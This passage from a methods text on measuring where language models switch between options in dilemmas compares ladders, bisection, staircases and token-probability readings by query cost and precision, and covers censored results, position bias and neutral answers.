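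Allowing a "no preference" answer helps to show whether a zone reflects indifference. A model that is indifferent at amounts from $5,000 to $50,000 should give that answer within the zone and choose firmly outside it. It would have two flip points, one from "keep" to "no preference" and one from "no preference" to "disclose". If the model never answered "no preference" and still picked whichever option came first, indifference would be a less convincing explanation.

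A drawback of allowing neutral answers is that some models give them almost every time. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing pairs of values. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%. In detailed dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly picked a side, while some 8-billion-parameter models from Mistral were neutral in nearly all of them.

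The effect of allowing neutral answers depended on where models could give them. Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values by what each model said it preferred in direct comparisons and again by what it chose in the dilemmas, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers only in the direct comparisons raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because weak preferences no longer distorted the ranking. When models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few clear choices remained.

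An experimenter who wants a flip point should therefore ask the forced question first, then repeat part of the ladder with the neutral option. "No preference" and "it depends" should be separate answers. A model that answers "it depends" may have a firm preference once the prompt gives more detail about the client or the stranger, which is different from valuing both options equally.

The results also need a format that doesn't turn every outcome into a single number. For the four models in the first table, accurate entries would be:

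- above $10 million, with no disclosures in 50 answers at that stake
- $5,000 with disclosure listed first and $50,000 with it listed second
- two changes, at $5,000 and $500,000
- not measurable, with 60% refusals

A censored value should not enter a ranking as if it were exact. Buecheler and colleagues make this one of their rules and mark upper and lower bounds with different symbols. If a model's share is near 50% for every sentence they tested, they take this as a sign that the model is not doing the task. They excluded Llama 3.1 8B from comparisons between models for this reason, as it picked the first product in about 97% of trials. They also dropped Nova Pro because it gave no usable answer in 21% of trials.

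Leaving out censored values biases an average, as with the items that had no flip point in the study of delayed payments. Using the median often avoids this problem. Suppose five models have flip points of $3,000, $16,000, $40,000, above $10 million and above $10 million. The median is $40,000 whatever the last two values are, but the mean is unknown. If the third model's flip point were also above $10 million, the experimenter could report only that the median is above $10 million.

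## Query cost and precision compared

The number of queries needed to find a flip point depends mainly on how sharply the model switches. If it switches abruptly, a short search locates the flip point as exactly as a full ladder does. When the switch is gradual, precision depends on how many queries fall near the flip point, which varies widely between designs.

### Finding a sharp switch

On a ladder with 11 rungs, a sharp chooser can switch in 12 places: below the lowest rung, in one of the ten gaps, or above the highest rung. Each answer in a bisection search roughly halves the number of places left. Three answers can distinguish only eight places, but four can distinguish 16, so four are enough. A ladder with 41 rungs has 42 places and needs six answers, which can distinguish up to 64. Making the ladder four times as fine therefore adds 30 rungs but only two search questions.

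The studies described earlier made many more calls than this:

| Measurement | Calls made | Answers needed for a sharp chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Token gamble, 11 rungs with 50 repeats | 550 | 4 |
| Dollar gamble, 41 rungs with 50 repeats | 2,050 | 6 |
| One sales cue, 8 premiums with 24 repeats for each of 6 product pairs | 1,152 | 24 |
| 27 delayed payments, up to 20 halvings each | at most 540 | about 270, to the nearest dollar |

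Most of the extra calls in the first three rows test the assumptions behind a four-answer search: that the model always gives the same answer at a given stake, that it switches only once, and that option order doesn't affect its answer. On the token ladder, 50 repeats allow 25 answers in each order. In the shopping audit by Buecheler and colleagues, the 24 repeats consist of six answers for each combination of cued product and position. That audit used 113,472 trials, plus 49,824 queries to Jev, the model that returns probabilities.

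Repeats also make it easier to detect a second switch. Mikaelson and colleagues reject a choice curve if the share of sure choices falls from one rung to the next by more than five percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors. Near an even split, the drop must exceed about 22 points with 50 answers per rung and about 45 points with ten, so a ladder with few repeats would miss all but the largest reversals.

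An experimenter could check a sharp chooser with 44 calls instead of 550. After a four-answer search, they would ask ten more times at each of the two rungs around the switch and ten times at each end of the ladder, with the options in both orders. This would confirm that the switch is sharp and that the two ends differ, but it could miss other switches on the ladder.

The 540 calls in the last row of the table covered 27 items, with almost no checking of each one. Stopping each search at the nearest dollar would have saved about ten halvings, enough for a second search on the same item with different wording.

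### How much one answer reveals about a gradual chooser

For a gradual chooser, the value of an answer depends on where the experimenter asks. Suppose the choice curve is logistic, the experimenter already knows its spread b, and only m, the logarithm of the flip point, is unknown. Statisticians measure what an answer reveals about m by its Fisher information. For an answer with two possible values, this is

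I = (dp/dm)² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of disclosing at the tested stake. The numerator is large if a small shift in the flip point would change p a lot. The denominator is the variance of a single answer.

For the logistic curve, p falls at a rate of p(1 − p)/b as m rises. Substituting this into the formula gives

I = p(1 − p)/b².

The information is greatest at the flip point, where p is one half and I equals 1/(4b²). Independent answers add up, so n answers there contain n/(4b²). The smallest standard error an unbiased estimate can have in a large sample is one divided by the square root of the information:

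SE = 2b/√n.

For the invented model, b is 0.2, so 104 questions at exactly the right stake would give a standard error of 0.039 on the log10 scale. In dollars, the 95% interval would run from about $13,300 to $18,900 around the true flip point of $15,850.

Questions elsewhere are worth less. The next table compares them with a question at the flip point.

| Stake | P(disclose) | Information compared with the flip point |
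|---|---|---|
| $15,850 | 50% | 100% |
| $10,000 | 27% | 79% |
| $31,600 | 82% | 60% |
| $100,000 | 98% | 7% |
| $1 million | 99.99% | 0.05% |

Asking at a price twice or half the flip point reduces precision only a little. But if the flip point is $15,850, it takes about 14 answers at $100,000, or 2,000 at $1 million, to locate it as precisely as one answer at the flip point itself.

### The price of covering the whole range

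A ladder asks equally often at every rung, wherever the flip point is. If the rungs are a distance d apart and each gets r answers, the total information is

(r/b²) × the sum of p(1 − p) over all rungs.

When the rungs are close enough together, the sum is approximately the area under p(1 − p) divided by d. That area equals b, because the slope of the choice curve is p(1 − p)/b and the curve rises from 0 to 1. The total information is therefore r/(bd), and the standard error is

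SE = √(bd/r).

A ladder for the invented model from $10 to $10 million, in steps of 0.5 log10 units, has 13 rungs. With eight answers per rung, it takes 104 questions and gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.5/8), or about 0.11. The 95% interval now runs from about $9,600 to $26,300. The 16 answers at $10,000 and $31,600 supply 87% of the information, and the other 88 answers supply the rest.

To see how many queries this wastes, let R be the width of the range and N the number of questions on the ladder, which is roughly rR/d. The squared standard error is then bR/N for the ladder and 4b²/n for questions at the flip point. Setting the two equal gives

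N/n = R/(4b).

With a range of 6 and a spread of 0.2, the ladder needs 7.5 times as many questions, or about eight times as many counting both end rungs. A narrower range reduces the number of questions proportionally.

The formula also shows that a ladder becomes more wasteful as the model becomes sharper, but the approximation is no longer accurate when the rungs are more than about four spreads apart. If the invented model had a spread of 0.02, the same ladder would produce unanimous answers at every rung, and the formula's standard error of 0.035 would be meaningless. The answers would show only that the flip point lies between $10,000 and $31,600. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in that gap on the log scale, guessing the middle gives a typical error of d/√12, or 0.14, however many repeats there are.

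### What real searches achieve

Experimenters can't place every question at the flip point because they don't yet know where it is. They usually don't know the spread, b, either, and the estimate depends on it. A share of 62% at $20,000 implies a flip point of about $15,900 if b is 0.2, but $17,800 if b is 0.1.

The next table compares designs on the invented model. The figures follow from the model's assumed choice curve and the assumption that answers in separate contexts are independent.

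| Design | Questions | Typical error (log10 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Every question at the flip point | 104 | 0.04 |
| Staircase from $1 million, steps of 0.5 | 104 | 0.05 |
| Bisection, 17 repeats at each of 6 stakes, curve fitted to all answers | 102 | 0.05 |
| Pilot, then a ladder over a narrower range | 104 | 0.065 |
| Ladder over the full range, 13 rungs with 8 repeats | 104 | 0.11 |
| Plain bisection | 6 | 0.26 |

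Once the staircase has settled, its questions provide on average 58% as much information as a question asked at the flip point. Steps of 0.2 would raise this to 80%, but the staircase would take longer to come down from $1 million. Averaging every stake it visits after settling gives about the same error as fitting a curve.

Plain bisection needs by far the fewest queries, but its error of 0.26 amounts to a factor of 1.8 in dollars, and asking more questions barely helps. After six answers, the remaining range is only 0.09 wide, so later answers can move the estimate by less than 0.05. Repeating the question 17 times at each stake makes bisection much less likely to discard the half of the range that contains the flip point. The answers are also concentrated around the flip point, and fitting a curve to all of them uses far more of the data than keeping only the final range.

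In the pilot in the fourth row, the experimenter asks twice at each power of ten, or 14 questions in total. If the answers suggest that the flip point lies between $3,160 and $100,000, the experimenter can divide the other 90 questions among five rungs in that range. A ladder over the full range would need about 310 questions to reach the same precision. The saving depends on the narrower range containing the flip point.

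Estimating the spread from the same data adds little to the error in the flip point estimate for either the staircase or the full ladder, because their questions fall on both sides of the flip point. The standard error of the spread would be about 0.04 for the staircase and 0.06 for the ladder.

Comparing two models takes more data, since both flip points are uncertain. Suppose their flip points differ by a factor of two and both have a spread of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about 50 questions per model with a staircase, or about 230 per model with the 13-rung ladder.

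### False precision

A search can report a flip point to more decimal places than are meaningful. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* allowed up to 20 halvings per item, which would narrow the range for the item that flipped between $924 and $925 to less than a tenth of a cent. That range applies only to one exact prompt, and a small change in wording could move the flip by many dollars.

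The distance between a ladder's rungs limits how precisely it can locate the flip point of a model that switches abruptly. The token ladder's rungs are one token apart, which explains why GPT-5.6 Sol's flip point of 9.50 tokens has an interval from 9.02 to 9.98. Mikaelson and colleagues calculate this interval from the profile likelihood. For each possible flip point, they find the slope that best fits the answers, and they keep the flip points whose fit is not significantly worse than the best one. Because unanimous answers at 9 and 10 tokens fit any flip point between them, more repeats would leave the interval almost unchanged, but an extra rung at 9.5 would halve it.

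Claude Opus 5, which answers less consistently, has a much narrower interval on the same ladder. Its flip point for its own tokens is 9.10, with an interval from 8.96 to 9.20. Unlike unanimous answers, mixed answers near the flip point show how close a rung is to it. But some of the mixture may come from position bias, since changing the order of the options moved Opus 5's flip point by 0.95 tokens in the stability tests. The interval applies to the average over both orders, and the flip point for either order alone could lie well outside it.

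Intervals for differences between flip points can mislead even more. When GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens would earn it extra computing power, its measured flip point did not move, and the bootstrap interval for the shift was −0.18 to 0.16 tokens. A bootstrap simulates new answers at the rungs already tested, so it captures variation in the answers but not uncertainty about where the flip falls between rungs. Each flip point could be anywhere between 9 and 10 tokens, so the true shift could be almost a full token in either direction. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their charts by shading one rung on each side of zero. When they test whether a realistic scenario moves a flip point, they require the whole interval for the shift to lie more than half a rung from zero.

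Whether a model's switch counts as sharp also depends on the spacing of the rungs. The study measures the range of stakes over which the probability of the sure choice rises from 25% to 75%, and counts the switch as gradual if that range is at least one step wide. For a logistic curve, the range is 2 ln 3 times the spread b, or about 2.2b. The invented model's range is 0.44, so its switch would count as sharp on a ladder with steps of 0.5 and gradual on one with steps of 0.25. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched gradually in several of the study's tests, and the other models rarely or never did.

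The dollar ladder has finer steps, each 2.5% of the gamble's average payoff. Even so, the spacing alone could account for a difference of one or two percentage points between two choosers with sharp switch points.

### Precision about one prompt or about a dilemma

More repeats reduce only the error that comes from varying answers. For the bestseller claim, Buecheler and colleagues collected 144 answers at each premium, enough to measure a share near 50% to within about four percentage points. The 95% interval for the flip point is still wide, from 10.9% to 17.1%, because they calculated it by resampling whole product pairs and the pairs differ considerably. They warn that even this interval may be too narrow because there are only six pairs.

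Wording has a similar effect. The audit used a language model to rewrite one product description in twelve ways, keeping the facts and cues the same. GPT-4o's flip point ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across the rewrites. Varying the instruction to the model across four versions also moved the flip points of the strongest cues by up to about eight percentage points. The audit treats 3% as its practical resolution, although many of its sampling errors are smaller.

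The best division of queries therefore depends on the claim that the experimenter wants to make. Suppose the invented model's flip point varies between wordings of the dilemma with a standard deviation of 0.3 log10 units, and the aim is to estimate the average over wordings. If k is the number of wordings and N the total number of staircase questions, the standard error is approximately

√(0.3²/k + 0.27/N).

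The staircase with steps of 0.5 has a variance of 0.27 per question. Splitting 600 questions evenly across six wordings gives a standard error of 0.12. Splitting them across thirty wordings, with 20 questions each, halves the error to about 0.06, provided that each staircase starts near the flip point.

### Costs peculiar to language models

In experiments on people, a short test mainly saves the participant's time. An experimenter can ask a language model many questions at once, so the number of rounds matters as well as the number of questions. If each reply takes ten seconds, a staircase of 104 questions takes about 17 minutes, because each question depends on the previous answer. Bisection with 17 repeats at each of six stakes takes about one minute, because the repeats at each stake can run in parallel. A ladder can finish in about ten seconds if the provider accepts all the requests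 together.

This advantage shrinks in a large study, because staircases for 50 dilemmas can run side by side and still take 17 minutes in total. But if a provider discounts large batches and returns them hours later, a ladder needs only one batch, while a staircase needs one for every step.

Providers usually charge by the text token (a word or part of a word, unrelated to the play money in the gambles). Asking about each row separately repeats the scenario every time. If the scenario takes 300 text tokens and each of eleven rows takes 20, separate questions use 3,520 text tokens and a joint list uses 520, about a seventh as many.

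Fifty replies to a joint list contain 550 choices, but the model may settle on one switching row in each reply and fill in the other rows to match. The experimenter then has only 50 independent observations, and the formula √(bd/r) no longer applies. The standard error has to come from how much the switching row varies between replies. The joint format can also move the flip point, as it did for Opus 5, and more replies would not correct that.

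Reasoning can cost far more than the prompt. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, 104 answers require 104,000 reasoning tokens, compared with about 33,000 tokens for all the prompts. Reasoning might reduce the number of questions needed if it makes choices sharper. If it halved the spread, the number of questions needed at the flip point would fall by three quarters, so reasoning would save money only if it made each query less than four times as expensive. Reasoning can also move the flip point, so the experimenter should choose the setting that matches the intended use. Several leading models do not allow reasoning to be turned off, so Mikaelson and colleagues dropped their comparison with and without prompted reasoning for the leading models.

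### Reading the choice curve from token probabilities

Repeated sampling is unnecessary if the experimenter can see the model's answer probabilities. At $10,000, the invented model discloses with a probability of 27%. Estimating this with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 sampled answers, while a single reading of the probabilities shows it directly. In the nappy-shopping test described under bisection, the variance of the sampled choices was 24 times that of the probabilities, so one reading gave as much precision as about 24 sampled choices.

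*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* explains why this works for answers of a single text token. Before it chooses a token, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If u is the logit and T the temperature, the log odds of disclosure are

(u(disclose) − u(keep))/T.

This is the same quantity as (s − m)/b in the formula for the choice curve. If the curve is logistic, readings at two stakes are enough to calculate both m and b. Readings at a few more stakes would test whether it is logistic. The number of queries then falls from about a hundred to perhaps six, one at each of three stakes in both option orders.

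The study used the logits of open-weight models. For closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it treated the logits as hidden and estimated preferences from repeated choices. If a provider reports the probabilities of the most likely tokens, an experimenter can use those instead of repeated choices, as long as both answers are among them.

The two probabilities rarely add up to 100%, because the model could begin its reply with some other word. The study calls their sum the completeness index. Suppose the invented model gives 25% to "disclose", 68% to "keep" and 7% to everything else. The index is 0.93, and the probability of disclosure among valid answers is 25/93, or 27%. If the index were 0.1, 90% of the probability would be on other openings, such as the start of an explanation, and the ratio between the two labels would be weak evidence of the model's eventual choice.

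The method is harder to use when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of "disclose" may differ from one chain of reasoning to the next. An experimenter can generate several chains and average the final probabilities, which is more precise than counting the final answers. But if the reasoning has settled the choice, each probability will be close to 0 or 1 and averaging will be only slightly more precise than counting.

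An exact probability can still change with the prompt. Across the twelve models in the study, preferences usually kept the same order but varied in strength when the experimenters moved an option to another position or added a clearly worse third option. Such changes reverse a choice only when the model is close to indifference, as it always is at a flip point. Reading probabilities removes sampling error, but the experimenter still has to vary the order and the wording.

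A probability that a model returns as its output also needs checking. Jev returns one for each option, but Buecheler and colleagues used only its preferred option and did not treat the probabilities as choice frequencies. Jev's flip points also depended on the input format. The premium for the bestseller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when the product descriptions were structured data instead of ordinary text.

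### The designs side by side

The table below summarises the designs for a single dilemma. Errors are in log10 units for the invented model, with a spread of 0.2 and a range from $10 to $10 million. Position bias can affect every design, so the options have to appear in both orders.

| Design | Cost | Order effects | Precision | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder in fresh contexts | 104 queries, all in parallel | None between questions | 0.11; one gap between rungs for a sharp chooser | Most questions are far from the flip point |
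| Ladder in one prompt | One reply per complete list | Rows can influence one another | Depends on how much the switching row varies between replies | The format itself moves the flip point |
| Pilot followed by a narrower ladder | 104 queries in two rounds | Pilot answers determine the second range | 0.065 | The second range misses the flip point |
| Plain bisection | 6 queries in sequence | Every answer determines the next stake | 0.09-wide range for a sharp chooser; error of 0.26 for a gradual one | One unlikely answer traps the search |
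| Bisection with repeats | 102 queries in six rounds | Majority answers determine the next stake | 0.05 | It cannot detect a second switch |
| Staircase | 104 queries in sequence | Each answer moves the next stake, but later answers can correct it | 0.05; up to half a step for a sharp chooser | It runs to its limit if disclosure never reaches 50% |
| Bayesian search | About 100 queries in sequence | All earlier answers determine the next stake | 0.04 at best | A wrong assumed curve makes the result look too certain |
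| Token probabilities | About 6 readings, all in parallel | None between questions in fresh contexts | No sampling error if the curve is logistic | It needs access to the probabilities and answers without reasoning |
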